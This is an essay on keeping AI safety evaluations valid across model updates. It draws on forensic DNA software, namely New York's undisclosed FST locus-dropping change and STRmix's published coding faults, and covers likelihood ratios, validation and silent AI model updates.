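# Keeping safety evaluations valid when AI models are updated, with evidence from forensic DNA software

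## What is validated, and what can an update change?

A safety evaluation of an AI model tests how the model behaves when someone asks it for dangerous help, tries to get around its safeguards or gives it a task in which it could do damage. The results describe the model that the testers used. Developers keep changing their models after release, sometimes without changing the name, and each change raises the question of whether the old results still hold. Crime laboratories face the same question about the software they use to interpret DNA evidence.

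Forensic scientists call this testing validation. The official British definition, in the Forensic Science Regulator's *Software validation for DNA mixture interpretation*, is the process of providing evidence that a method is "fit for the specific purpose intended". Draft guidelines from the Scientific Working Group on DNA Analysis Methods, a body of North American forensic scientists, add that validation should show a method's "potential limitations" as well as its reliability (SWGDAM, 2026). Calling a program validated therefore means claiming that this version works, in this configuration, for this use, within these limits. If any of these four parts is missing, the label is a poor guide to reliability. American auditors, for example, check that a laboratory carried out the required kinds of study, but the audit has no mechanism for assessing how reliably the method performed, according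 to *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology by Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024).

The history of DNA software is useful evidence about updates because it is long and partly public. Published comparisons going back to 2014 name the versions tested, so readers can follow a program such as STRmix from one release to the next. Professional bodies have written rules on when a laboratory must validate again. The results are used in court, where defence lawyers have a strong motive to find faults and experts to help them. The comparison with AI is loose in one respect, since a language model can be asked almost any question, rather than the one narrow kind a DNA program handles.

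### DNA mixtures and the likelihood ratio

A forensic DNA test examines about two dozen places in the genome, called loci. At each locus a person has two alleles, one from each parent, and alleles differ in how many times a short stretch of DNA repeats. The laboratory copies the DNA at these loci, and an instrument plots the result as a row of peaks. A peak's position identifies the allele, and its height roughly reflects the amount of DNA. A sample from one person shows one or two peaks at a locus. A sample from a gun that two people handled may show four, and the chart doesn't show which peaks came from the same person. The copying also produces small false peaks, called stutter, beside the real ones. In a very small sample, a real allele may not appear (drop-out), or a stray one may appear (drop-in).

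Older methods sorted each combination of contributors' alleles into possible or impossible. Probabilistic genotyping software gives each combination a weight instead, and reports a likelihood ratio, or LR:

LR = Pr(E | Hp) / Pr(E | Hd)

E stands for the DNA data. Hp is the prosecution's proposition, usually that the suspect and some number of unknown people contributed to the sample; Hd is the defence's, that all the contributors were unknown people. The software finds each of the two probabilities by adding up over every combination of genotypes, S1, S2 and so on, that could lie behind the peaks. In the form that Gill, Benschop and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems*, give:

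Pr(E | H) = Σj Pr(E | Sj) × Pr(Sj | H)

The factor Pr(E | Sj) measures how well a combination explains the peaks, based on the program's model of peak heights, stutter and drop-out. The factor Pr(Sj | H) is the probability of the combination before the peaks are considered, based on tables of how common each allele is in a population. Under Hp, any combination that lacks the suspect's genotype has a probability of zero. An update can change either factor. For example, a new stutter model changes Pr(E | Sj), and a new population table changes Pr(Sj | H).

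Forensic scientists assume that the loci are independent of one another, which allows them to multiply the LRs across loci. Take three loci with invented numbers:

| Locus | Pr(E given Hp) | Pr(E given Hd) | LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

The combined LR is 6 × 4 × 0.5 = 12, so the data are twelve times as probable if the suspect contributed as they are if he did not. This does not mean the odds that he contributed are twelve to one, because those odds also depend on the other evidence. If that evidence put the odds at 1 to 100, the DNA result would raise them to 12 to 100.

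Multiplication is also why small changes to the software matter. If a new version left out locus 3, the one that favours the defence, the LR would double to 24. Twenty loci with an LR of 6 each give a total of about 3.7 million billion. A fault that raised every one of those LRs by a tenth would raise the total almost sevenfold, and nobody could detect the fault from the total alone.

The choice of propositions can matter more than any of this. Butler and colleagues reproduce a textbook example in which the same data from two loci give an LR of 2,895 if the alternative contributor is an unrelated person, but 8 if it is the suspect's untested brother, who probably shares many of his alleles.

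### What tests on known samples can show

Laboratories can make their own test cases by mixing DNA from known people in known proportions. They then compare the mixture with the profiles of contributors and non-contributors. Coble, Buckleton and colleagues (2016) recommend both comparisons in *DNA Commission of the International Society for Forensic Genetics*. They also ask developers to disclose how often a contributor gets an LR below 1 and how often a non-contributor gets an LR above 1, which is a false inclusion.

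A laboratory that knows who contributed to a sample knows whether the LR should be above or below 1, but not how large it should be. A laboratory can check a thermometer against a known temperature, but the LR is a ratio of two probabilities that depend on a model and a set of assumptions. For any given sample, Butler and colleagues write, "there is no single, true likelihood ratio". This makes updates hard to judge. If the old version gives a known contributor an LR of 100 million and the new version gives 1 million, both are correctly above 1, and there is no reference value to show which is better or whether the change is a fault.

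One partial substitute uses a mathematical property of LRs. The share of non-contributors who get an LR above some value x should be at most 1/x, so no more than one in a thousand should get an LR above 1,000. Testers can check this only for moderate values, and they need many comparisons to do it. Checking an LR of a billion directly would take more than a billion comparisons with non-contributors, unless testers used statistical methods that deliberately oversample the rare cases.

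Another substitute is to do the calculation twice. The Forensic Science Regulator suggests that separate programmers independently write the software in two languages and compare the outputs. Two programs in regular use, EuroForMix and DNAStatistX, already come close to this because they implement the same theory in separately written code. Agreement between them is good evidence that each performs the calculation correctly, but no evidence that the theory is right, because a mistake in the shared model would appear in both.

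### How an update can break each part of the claim

The version is the most obvious part of what is validated. Coble and colleagues recommend that developers number every version and every build (a particular compiled copy of the program) and validate each one independently, documenting any exceptions, because a change to one component may alter how others behave. Testing only the changed component can miss the resulting problems. They also want safeguards that prevent developers from making a substantial change without a new version number. New York's crime laboratory altered its Forensic Statistical Tool after validation, which shows why these recommendations are needed.

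Configuration, which covers the settings, the equipment and the choices analysts make, can have a very large effect on results. In one exercise that Gill and colleagues describe, participants used the same program, LRmix, on the same mixture and reported LRs from 2,600 to 320 trillion. Most of the spread came from human decisions, such as what probability to enter for drop-in and drop-out, and some unresolved peaks made it worse. A study of STRmix found better agreement, but 9 of 173 responses on one sample wrongly excluded a real contributor because the analysts had assumed one contributor too few. An update that changes a default value can therefore undo a validation even if the algorithm stays the same, as can a change of chemical kit in a laboratory that keeps its software.

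An update can also give a program a new use. Several programs now search DNA databases for possible suspects, as well as comparing a sample with one named person. The calculation is much the same, but a laboratory needs different evidence for each use. An LR of 1,000 may mean a good deal when the police already have a suspect for other reasons. In a search of five million people, the 1/x bound would allow up to 5,000 non-contributors, on average, to score above 1,000. A laboratory that has validated only the comparison with a named suspect, and then installs an update with a search function, has no validation evidence for searches.

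Limits are the part of a validation that can most easily become wrong after an update without anyone noticing. Some laboratories accept mixtures of up to four people, or samples down to 100 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of DNA, because their own experiments supported the method that far. A new version may extend or shrink the range over which the software is reliable, but the limit in the laboratory's manual will still be based on tests of the old version until somebody repeats them.

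### The layers of a deployed AI system

An AI product has more parts than a DNA program, and the model proper is only one of them. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, separate changes to the model from changes to the system around it, and from differences between the surfaces on which people meet it, such as a chatbot and an API (the interface through which other companies' software calls the model). The main layers are these:

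| Layer | What it is | A change that could leave the name alone |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers, learned in training, that turn input into output | Further training, if the name is an alias |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text | New wording on what to refuse |
| Safety classifiers | Separate models that screen requests or replies | A higher threshold for blocking |
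| Retrieval | A search step that adds documents to the model's input | A new collection of documents |
| Tools | Functions the model can call, such as a web browser | Permission to run code |
| Routing | Rules that decide which model handles a request | More traffic to a smaller model |
| Numerical precision | How many bits the system uses for each weight | Four bits in place of sixteen |

Every layer in the table can change while the model's name stays the same, although for the weights this depends on the type of name. A snapshot is one fixed, identifiable version of a model, and an alias is a name that can be moved from one snapshot to another. The alias deepseek-chat, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, pointed to a succession of models over ten documented releases in nineteen months. Anthropic accepts aliases for some of its earlier Claude models. Its 2025 *Models overview* said that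 an alias would usually move to a new snapshot within a week of the snapshot's release, and recommended specific versions for products that needed consistent behaviour.

An alias and a snapshot can have names of the same form. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias but claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, because the company stopped putting dates in its identifiers with the 4.6 generation. The two are easy to confuse, and Abraham and Bucknall list claude-sonnet-4-6 as an alias in one passage but treat the identifiers of that generation as fixed in another.

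A developer can announce a change to a model and still keep the model's name. OpenAI announced on May 28, 2026 that it was updating GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API, and it kept the name. A silent update affects behaviour without public disclosure, and it need not change the weights. Abraham and Bucknall, whose Silent Updates Scorecard grades companies on what they disclose, count unannounced changes to a safety classifier or a routing rule as silent updates. Differences in numerical precision are less visible. Together AI and Groq both host OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b using the same published weights. Together AI states that it uses a four-bit format, but Groq does not disclose its precision, so customers cannot tell whether the two services run the model in the same way.

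The four parts of a validation claim carry over to such a system fairly directly. The snapshot is the version, and most of the other layers are configuration. Tools belong partly under use, because a model tested as a chatbot does a different job once it can run code or spend money. The limits are the languages, conversation lengths and kinds of attack that the testers tried. A snapshot identifier therefore does not fix the whole system. Anthropic commits to keeping the weights and configuration behind an existing identifier unchanged, but reserves the right to change what it calls serving infrastructure, which includes the request router, the safety classifiers and the logic that selects each word of the output. It describes the resulting differences in behaviour as occasional and minor. A developer who relied on a safety evaluation of that snapshot would still want to know whether the classifiers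 had changed, which the identifier does not show.

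## What happened when New York changed its DNA software after validation?

New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner runs the city's DNA laboratory, which used its own probabilistic genotyping program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST). The laboratory began using FST on real cases in April 2011, after a full validation. By July it had taken the program offline, rewritten part of it and returned it to use, without repeating the validation or telling the state body that had approved it. A defence expert found the change in 2016. The laboratory had used FST in about 1,350 cases by the time it retired the program at the start of 2017.

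### Approval and the first rewrite

Two of the laboratory's scientists, Theresa Caragine and Adele Mitchell, invented FST, and outside consultants wrote the code. FST was simpler than STRmix. Buckleton and Curran (2020), in *Clarification of the facts around locus dropping in the FST software*, class it as semi-continuous, meaning it works from the list of alleles present and makes no direct use of peak heights. It covered fifteen loci and calculated four LRs for every comparison, one each using allele frequencies for Asian, Black, Caucasian and Hispanic populations. The laboratory reported the lowest of the four to err in the defendant's favor.

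The validation used 439 mixtures of DNA from two or three people. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) describes how the staff made some mixtures from blood and cheek swabs and others from objects that several people had handled, such as a pen or a computer mouse. A few samples contained DNA from somebody who was not meant to be there, even though the staff had cleaned some of the objects with bleach beforehand. The laboratory compared each mixture with its known contributors and with 1,246 people who had not contributed. It had also hoped to cover four-person mixtures but did not validate FST for them.

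The New York State Commission on Forensic Science approved FST on the basis of this study. Its DNA Subcommittee had voted unanimously for the program in 2010 without seeing the source code. So the approval depended on FST's results, which came from the version that existed before April 2011.

Soon after the launch, staff found a problem in the program's mathematics that could skew a result, according to an affidavit by Eugene Lien, a technical leader in the laboratory. The affidavit is quoted in *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* (2017), by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica. The laboratory took FST offline, had portions of it re-coded and ran what it called a performance check. It then went back to casework, in July 2011 according to ProPublica or in June according to Matthews and colleagues.

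*Quantifying the Impact of Post-Validation Modifications to Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)* (Adams, Lorenz and colleagues, 2019) reports that the performance check compared likelihood ratios from before and after the change for only twelve samples. In two of the twelve, the new version left one locus out of the calculation. The laboratory added four more samples to the check in 2013, and the new version left out no loci in those.

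### How the program dropped a locus

The part of the new code that left loci out was a function called CheckFrequencyForRemoval. It ran on every comparison, as follows:

1. At each locus, it listed all the alleles seen in the evidence, combining the results if the laboratory had copied and measured the sample more than once.
2. It looked up how common each of these alleles was in one of the four populations, and added the frequencies together.
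3. If the sum was 0.97 or more, it marked the locus for removal. If not, it tried the next population, until it had tried all four.
4. It deleted every marked locus from the evidence, from the suspect's profile and from the profiles of any known contributors. FST then calculated the LRs from the loci that were left.

One population was enough to remove a locus from all four calculations. For example, if the allele frequencies at a locus sum to 0.98 in the Asian table and 0.85 in the other three, the function drops that locus from all four LRs, so the lowest LR, which is the one reported, also omits it. In a comment above the function, the programmers described it as removing alleles, but it removes whole loci.

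The threshold appears to have been a workaround for allele frequencies in FST that sometimes summed to more than 1. The frequencies of all the alleles at a locus should sum to exactly 1, so those in one sample should never exceed that. One reason they did was that FST, like similar programs, gave very rare alleles a minimum frequency, and several of these in one sample could push the total over 1. Stray alleles and repeated measurements made this more likely because they lengthened the list of alleles. A total above 1 is a serious problem for any program that calculates the probability of "some other allele" by subtracting the total from 1, because the result is negative. Matthews and colleagues criticise the laboratory for removing the loci where this might happen instead of fixing the cause.

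The effect on a defendant depends on what the missing locus would have contributed. The laboratory translated LRs into words for its reports, using this scale, with a matching one below 1 for results that favour the defence:

| LR | Support for the prosecution's proposition |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Limited |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate |
| 100 to 1,000 | Strong |
| Over 1,000 | Very strong |

If fourteen loci together give an LR of 50, and the fifteenth, where the suspect fits the evidence badly, gives 0.1, the full result is 50 × 0.1 = 5, which is limited support. If the function drops the fifteenth locus, the laboratory reports 50, or moderate support, and the jury never hears that one locus favored the defendant. The error can also help the defendant. If the fifteenth locus had given 10, the full result would have been 500, and dropping it would have lowered the label from strong to moderate.

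FST gave no sign that this had happened, so neither the defendant nor the analyst could tell. The edition of the analysts' manual in force in June 2016, the NYC Office of Chief Medical Examiner's *Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)* (2016), explains that the program skips a locus if the suspect's own profile is incomplete there, but it does not mention the 0.97 rule.

### Five years without access to the code

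Defence lawyers had been challenging FST almost from the start. In a Brooklyn hearing that ran from 2012 to 2014, they called some of the best-known DNA scientists in the United States, and one member of the state subcommittee that had approved FST testified that he would now vote against it. The laboratory had given the defence its validation data on paper in 2012, and the defence scanned the pages and typed out part of the data. But the laboratory refused to let them see the code, saying it was proprietary, so the experts criticised FST's design and testing, and none of them found the function.

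It is hard to see how anyone outside the laboratory could have discovered the change. Journal articles and sworn testimony described FST as using all the loci. Someone who suspected otherwise could have recalculated a case by hand or run the old version beside the new one, but only the laboratory had the formulas in working form and a copy of the old version.

In June 2016, in a federal prosecution for gun possession, Judge Valerie Caproni ordered the laboratory to give the defence FST's code, under a protective order that barred the defence from sharing it. Police had found two pistols in a Bronx apartment where the defendant, Kevin Johnson, sometimes stayed. FST gave an LR of 156 for his DNA on one gun and 66 million on the other. The LR of 156 is close enough to the boundary between moderate and strong that dropping a single locus with an LR of 0.6 would have raised the result across it,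 though no public evidence shows that FST dropped a locus in his case.

Nathaniel Adams, a computer scientist at a forensic consulting firm, read the code for the defence and found the function. He was the first defence expert to review FST's source code, according to Clarkson University's *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System*. He wrote that the correctness of the program's behaviour "should be seriously questioned" until it was tested more rigorously. ProPublica reported, in an investigation reprinted as Pacific Standard's *Negligent DNA Testing Has Affected Thousands of New York Criminal Cases* (2017), that the laboratory dismissed his criticisms as matters of style. Prosecutors withdrew the DNA evidence days before a hearing on whether the court should admit it. Johnson pleaded guilty anyway and received a 28-month sentence.

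Adams's findings stayed largely secret for another year, because the protective order covered his affidavits too. ProPublica asked the court to lift the order in September 2017, and the laboratory did not oppose the request. Caproni unsealed the code that October, and ProPublica put it online, where anyone could run it.

### The 2019 retest

Matthews and colleagues took version 2.5 of FST from the published code and made two copies, one with CheckFrequencyForRemoval working and one with it switched off. They ran the laboratory's own 439 validation mixtures through both. They had to write scripts to do this, because FST had no way of running samples in bulk from outside its browser page. Adams and two lawyers from New York defence organisations were co-authors, so the team was not neutral, but it published much of its output. The paper's appendix gives the full counts, which are more informative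 than the summary.

The function removed at least one locus in 104 of the 439 mixtures, or 23.7 per cent, so it did not affect only unusual samples. This is the strongest result in the paper because it does not depend on judging which version is right. The laboratory could have learned the same thing in 2011 by rerunning its validation set.

The verbal label changed in 36 of the 1,245 comparisons involving true contributors (2.9 per cent). Labels could change only in the 104 affected mixtures, which had at most three contributors each, so the 36 changes came from at most 312 comparisons. The rate among affected mixtures was therefore more than 11 per cent. The label moved towards excluding the true contributor in 24 of the 36 comparisons and in the other direction in 12. Three true contributors went from a result that supported their presence to one that counted against it, and one went the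 opposite way.

The results for innocent people matter more but are harder to interpret. Matthews and colleagues chose 40 of the 104 mixtures that had lost a locus, covering a range of DNA amounts and including 28 three-person mixtures. They compared each with 700 non-contributors, making 28,000 comparisons. The paper reports that the label changed in 115 of these, about 0.4 per cent, although the counts in its appendix add up to 116. In nearly all the rest, both copies of the program placed the person in the category most favourable to the defence. Among the 294 comparisons that at least one copy placed outside the extreme categories, the label changed in 39 per cent.

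The appendix allows a count of the false inclusions (non-contributors with an LR above 1) for each copy of the program:

| Support for the prosecution | Function off | Function on |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | 18 | 14 |
| Moderate | 4 | 7 |
| Strong | 0 | 1 |
| Very strong | 1 | 1 |
| All false inclusions | 23 | 23 |

The total number of false inclusions stayed the same, but some of them came from different comparisons. With the function on, five non-contributor results rose above 1, and five others that had been above 1 fell below it. (The text of the paper puts the second number at four.) Among the 18 results that were false inclusions in both copies, six received a stronger label with the function on and two a weaker one. Someone who compared only the totals would have concluded that the change made no difference. In a real case, each of the five new false inclusions would have led a laboratory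 to report support for the presence of a person's DNA on an object when it was not there.

Matthews and colleagues emphasise the difference between the false inclusion rate in their test, 0.08 per cent, and the 0.03 per cent that the laboratory reported in its validation study. The function did not cause this difference, although the comparison gives that impression, because the rate was also 0.08 per cent with the function off. The difference probably comes from the choice of samples. The 40 mixtures were chosen because they had triggered the function, which happens when a sample shows most of the common alleles at a locus, and it is easy to fit an innocent person to such a sample. The laboratory's figure covered all its mixtures and a different set of non-contributors.

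The paper also concludes that the function skewed results towards false inclusion, and press accounts have made the point more strongly. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) described a flaw that tended to overestimate the likelihood of guilt. The label changes do not support this, since 73 of the 116 among non-contributors were towards exclusion and 43 towards inclusion. Both findings can be true, because Matthews and colleagues based theirs on a plot of all four LRs for each comparison, and an LR that rises from one in a billion to one in a million has moved towards inclusion without changing its label. Such a shift would not change what a court heard. The shifts that could have changed it went in both directions, and the ten that crossed an LR of 1 are too few to show a bias either way.

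A more basic limit is that nobody outside the laboratory has tested the real old version. Its code has never been released, so Matthews and colleagues imitated it by disabling one function in a later version. Lien's affidavit refers to portions of the software being re-coded, and the retest can't detect the effects of any other changes made at the same time. The retest shows how much the function changed the answers, but not how much better or worse they became, because the copy without the function can't be assumed correct. If the function was there to avoid a fault in the mathematics, switching it off probably brings the fault back at the loci where the results differ.

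### Whom did a missing locus favour?

A second group, Gasston, Kruijver and colleagues (2020), took a theoretical approach. In *An examination of aspects of the probabilistic genotyping tool*, they built a near clone of FST's model and applied it to three-person mixtures with five or six alleles at a locus, the kind most likely to reach the threshold. The group included John Buckleton, a developer of STRmix, which replaced FST in New York. They asked whether dropping the locus was conservative, meaning that it lowered the LR and so favoured the defendant. On average, it was conservative at loci with six alleles but not at loci with five. It was usually conservative for suspects with rare alleles, but often not for suspects with common ones.

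A simplified calculation shows why the suspect's alleles matter. Suppose that three people left six different alleles at a locus, with no drop-out or drop-in, and that the suspect has two of the six, with frequencies p and q. If all three contributors are unknown, the six alleles can be arranged among them in 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 ways. If the suspect is one of the three, his two are accounted for, and the other four can be arranged in 24 ways. The frequencies of those four alleles appear in both probabilities and cancel, which leaves:

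LR = 24 / (720 × p × q) = 1 / (30 × p × q)

If the suspect has two fairly rare alleles, each with a frequency of 0.1, the LR is 3.3. The locus counts against him, so dropping it helps him. If he has two common alleles, each with a frequency of 0.25, the LR is 0.53, because those alleles were likely to be present anyway and two other people must still supply the four rarer ones. The locus then counts in his favour, and dropping it nearly doubles the combined LR. Dropping it hurts a suspect with two copies of one allele even more. Two other people cannot supply the remaining five alleles, so he could not have been one of the three contributors unless one allele was a stray.

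This fits the retest reasonably well. Dropping loci lowered more labels than it raised, among both contributors and non-contributors, but some people in each group got a higher LR than they would have otherwise. That the change favoured defendants on average is a reasonable answer to the charge that the laboratory had tilted the program against them, and Matthews and colleagues themselves found no evidence that it did so deliberately. But the average does little for an individual defendant with common alleles if the program discarded a locus that favoured them without any notice.

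### The laboratory's reasons and the official response

Lien's affidavit gives the laboratory's reason for not reporting the change: it "did not affect the methodology of the program", and so did not need to go to the commission or its DNA Subcommittee. There is a narrow sense in which this is right. As far as the public record shows, the function altered which loci entered the calculation and left the formula for each remaining locus alone. But the commission had approved a program that used every locus, on the evidence of a study of that program. Whether a rule that alters the input to about a quarter of the validation mixtures counts as a change of method depends on how one defines the word, and in 2011 the laboratory applied its own definition to its own software. (Professional bodies have since written rules on which changes are major and which are minor.)

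The performance check was too small to rule out label changes for true contributors. If all twelve samples had been two- or three-person mixtures that behaved like the validation set, the laboratory would have had at least a one-in-three chance of seeing no such change. Two of the samples did lose a locus, which was a sign that the new version handled some evidence differently. The staff had 439 mixtures they could use to find out how often it did so.

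The laboratory continued to defend FST after the code review. Its general counsel told Caproni that the office stood behind the science and that the redactions in Adams's affidavits had worsened public misunderstanding of the code. The laboratory said it moved to STRmix because FBI standards were changing, and denied that any deficiency in FST was the cause.

In September 2017 a coalition of defence lawyers wrote to the state's inspector general asking her to investigate the laboratory, citing FST and a separate method for very small samples. Her office was reviewing the letter that month, ProPublica reported, and the commission discussed the matter in private to avoid jeopardising a possible investigation. By late October the inspector general had not announced a decision. Neither her office nor the commission appears to have published a finding on the 2011 change. The Legal Aid Society,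 which represents many of the city's poorer defendants, was still asking for a review of all the cases some time after FST was retired, according to its *LAS Lauds Ruling Against Flawed DNA Software Forensic Statistical Tool*.

The city had a procedure for examining mistakes with FST. In 2014 an analyst ran the program on a sample of about 72 picograms, although the validation for that method of copying the DNA went no lower than 100. The error was discovered a year later because a Legal Aid lawyer asked about the case. The laboratory withdrew the result, and a committee that included an outside expert traced the causes in the NYC Office of Chief Medical Examiner's *Root Cause Analysis Report* (2015). The committee recommended a confirmation screen in the software and a clearer warning in the manual, which had such a warning by June 2016. The response was thorough, but it dealt with a user's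 mistake on one sample, so the committee had no reason to come across the 0.97 rule, which was in the program throughout and had removed loci from a quarter of the validation mixtures. A later edition of the manual, the NYC Office of Chief Medical Examiner's *Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)* (2021), still does not mention the rule, though it came out almost four years after the code became public.

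## What do the recorded faults in STRmix show about new versions?

STRmix, the program that replaced FST in New York, has a public record of its errors. Laboratories have used it in more than 700,000 criminal cases since 2012, according to STRmix's *Software Has Proven Highly Effective in Resolving Complex Mixed DNA Profiles*. The program's developers work mainly at ESR, a research company owned by the New Zealand government, and at the state laboratory Forensic Science South Australia. They call a coding fault that affects results a "miscode", and the list of miscodes on STRmix's website has thirteen numbered entries covering fifteen faults.

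As of January 2026, the developers had not revised the list since May 13, 2024, although they released a new version in fall 2025. The lack of new entries is only weak evidence that recent versions are free of faults, because several of the fifteen listed faults went unnoticed through many releases.

### Where the faults came from

The list gives the affected versions for every fault, which makes it possible to sort them by origin:

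| Origin | Number | Faults and affected versions |
|---|---|---|
| Present from early versions | 8 | Double-counted alleles (before 1.08); the Queensland fault (before 2.0.6); repeated random seeds (before 2.3.07); drop-in in database searches (1.0 to 2.4.05); three faults corrected together (before 2.4.08); duplicated peaks (2.0 to 2.6) |
| Introduced by an update | 6 | Heights of dropped-out alleles (from the 2.3 series to 2.4.04); contributor ordering (2.3.07); unnormalised weights (2.6.0 and 2.6.1); settings that changed unexpectedly (2.6.0 to 2.6.2); a wrong tally in a new function (2.6.0 to 2.8.0); artefact probabilities (2.10) |
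| Fixed, then brought back | 1 | Number overflow (2.0, then 2.4 to 2.7.0) |

Two of these faults could be classified differently. Version 2.0 may itself have introduced the duplicated-peaks fault, and the database-search fault spread to a new kind of stutter when version 2.4 began to model it. However these two are classified, updates introduced about half the faults. Three of those came with version 2.6.0, a large release that added a general model of stutter and a function called varNOC, which calculates an LR over a range of possible numbers of contributors. But a laboratory that refused updates would have kept the old faults.

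Fourteen of the faults were known by February 2021. In a reply to its critics, STRmix (2021) reported that the developers had found nine of them and users five. Eleven were found when someone recalculated an intermediate step separately and compared the answers. This check works even though no LR has a true value to check against, because a single step in a given model does have a right answer. The developers often did these recalculations while validating the next version, when laboratories were already using the faulty one.

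### The Queensland fault

*Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing* (2022) reports that in December 2014 analysts at Queensland Health noticed that a single comparison and a database search gave different likelihood ratios when they should have given the same one. The fault that caused this was in every version of STRmix before 2.0.6.

The fault occurred only in an unusual combination of circumstances, according to a public statement by STRmix (2016). The prosecution's proposition had to include a known contributor (such as the victim), the suspect and at least one unknown person, which limited the fault to mixtures of three or four people. It had to be possible for the unknown person to have the same profile as the known contributor, and no locus could exclude the suspect. This can happen when an analyst assumes more contributors than the peaks strictly require. The developers had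 thought the combination very unlikely and had not tested it in developmental validation, the testing a developer does before laboratories do their own. But analysts sometimes add a contributor for ordinary reasons, such as faint peaks below the laboratory's threshold, so how often the fault occurred depended on each laboratory's habits.

The fault could move an LR by about a factor of ten in either direction. Forensic Science South Australia searched about 17,000 calculations and found 15 that met the conditions for the fault and moved in the defendant's favour on recalculation. This count may leave out calculations that moved the other way. It reissued five statements containing six LRs. The largest change was from about 13 million to 500,000, and the smallest LR above 1 fell from 2 to 1. ESR found seven affected profiles among about 3,700 in New Zealand, all with LRs that had been too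 high, and reissued no statements.

In Queensland, the LR changed in 23 of the 60 cases the laboratory examined. The laboratory amended 24 statements before the cases came to court. Some of the amended statements reported the same LR as before, because Australian laboratories report any LR above 100 billion as 100 billion. Some defence briefs later wrongly claimed that results were false or materially altered in all 60 cases.

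The developers say they know of no false inclusion caused by the fault. This offers limited reassurance, because a laboratory doing casework does not know who contributed to a sample. It can find that a corrected LR is lower, but it cannot tell from this whether the suspect was innocent.

### Three faults that came with updates

STRmix weighs combinations of genotypes by a random search called Markov chain Monte Carlo. Several chains take small steps, or iterations, through possible explanations of the peaks. A combination's weight depends on how much of the search the chains spend on it, so the program has to count iterations. In version 2.0 the count could exceed 2,147,483,647, the largest number a standard 32-bit integer can hold. The developers fixed this in the 2.3 series but accidentally undid the fix while making the code more efficient, and the fault remained from version 2.4 to 2.7.0.

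An overflow usually stopped the program with an error message. In a few cases the run finished with the wrong weights, typically giving an LR that was too low, so the program could have excluded a true contributor. The developers say an analyst who reviewed the program's diagnostics should have noticed. They do not say who found the fault. Regression testing, which checks that a change has not damaged something that worked before, is meant to catch this kind of mistake. The developers would have caught it if they had kept a test from the first repair that pushed the count past the limit, and run it on every later release.

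The fault in version 2.3.07 came from an attempt to improve precision. The program estimates how much DNA each contributor left and how degraded it is. The new version sorted the contributors by amount but left the degradation values in their old order, so it could pair one person's amount with another's degradation. It then discarded unlikely genotypes based on the mismatched values. As a result, it sometimes spread its weights over genotype combinations it should have been able to tell apart, mainly when two people had left similar amounts of DNA that had degraded differently.

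The developers told users about this fault in February 2016, when they released version 2.3.08, but their published test of its effect dates from June 2020. STRmix's *Investigation into the effect on the LR due to miscode* (2020) compared the two versions on 30 mixtures of two, three or four people. The 90 LRs for known donors differed little. The 1,410 LRs for non-contributors varied more, which the developers had expected, because the program gives very little weight to the genotypes that fit a non-contributor, and small weights are unstable. They called the effect minimal. However, the mixtures represented ordinary casework, and the developers did not select them for contributors with similar amounts of DNA but different degradation. The test is therefore better evidence of the fault's average effect than of its effect when it occurred. The results for non-contributors appear only as a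 plot, without a count of how many crossed an LR of 1.

Versions 2.6.0 and 2.6.1 failed to normalise some weights (rescale them to add up to 1) when the suspect could fit the evidence only if some of his alleles had dropped out. In an ordinary calculation the difference was too small to appear in the report, according to STRmix (2019), which does not say who found the fault. With varNOC, LRs changed by less than a factor of ten, most clearly for non-contributors. Explanations with more contributors allow more drop-out, so without normalisation they counted for too much. The correction produced stronger exclusions, which means the fault had made non-contributors look less clearly excluded than they should have. A comparison with the previous version could not have revealed the varNOC errors, because varNOC did not exist before 2.6.0.

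### Why small version effects are hard to see

The random search means that two runs of one version on one sample give slightly different LRs. A difference between versions may therefore be nothing more than chance, and a real effect can hide behind it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that repeat runs scatter with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log10 scale, about a factor of two, and that a new version raises the LR by 0.1, or 26 per cent. If a tester averages n runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is:

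0.3 × √(2/n)

The tester needs 72 runs of each version before the shift is twice the standard error. Pooling many samples helps if the fault always shifts the LR in the same direction, but if it raises some LRs and lowers others, the shifts can cancel out.

A better method is to start both versions from the same seed, the number that fixes the sequence of random choices. STRmix (2020) used this method to test a correction to the wrong tally in varNOC. The developers ran version 2.8 with two different seeds, then ran a corrected copy with one of those seeds, producing 39,300 LRs each time. Changing the seed affected the LRs more than correcting the fault did. The method worked because the tally came after the random search. If an update changes the search, the two versions soon take different paths even from the same seed, and the tester has to go back to averaging.

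One early fault was in the random number seed. STRmix calculated the seed by multiplying the day, hour, minute and second at which the program started. Between midnight and 1 a.m. the hour is zero, so every run started in that period used the same seed. A laboratory that repeated a sample during that hour to measure run-to-run variation would have found almost none.

### Intended changes can move results further

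The fault list leaves out changes that the developers meant to make. Bright, Morawitz and colleagues (2022), in *Regression test of various versions of STRmix*, compared versions 2.5.10 and 2.9.1 on 71 mixtures of two or three people. The team, which consists of STRmix developers, found similar LRs for most of the 178 comparisons with true contributors. It examined four large differences in detail:

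| True contributor | LR in 2.5.10 | LR in 2.9.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 14 million | 2,300 |
| B | 0 | 100 million |
| C | 0 | 25 million |
| D | 0 | 1 |

All four depended on whether the program would accept a small peak as drop-in. For contributor C, the old version gave no weight at one locus to any explanation that included C's genotype. Because the program multiplies the LRs across loci, that zero made the total zero, however well the other loci fitted. The new version gave the right combination a weight of 0.00015, and the other loci then brought the total to 25 million. Contributor A's result moved the other way because the new version accepted drop-in less readily at one locus, where the LR fell from 5.7 to 0.00075.

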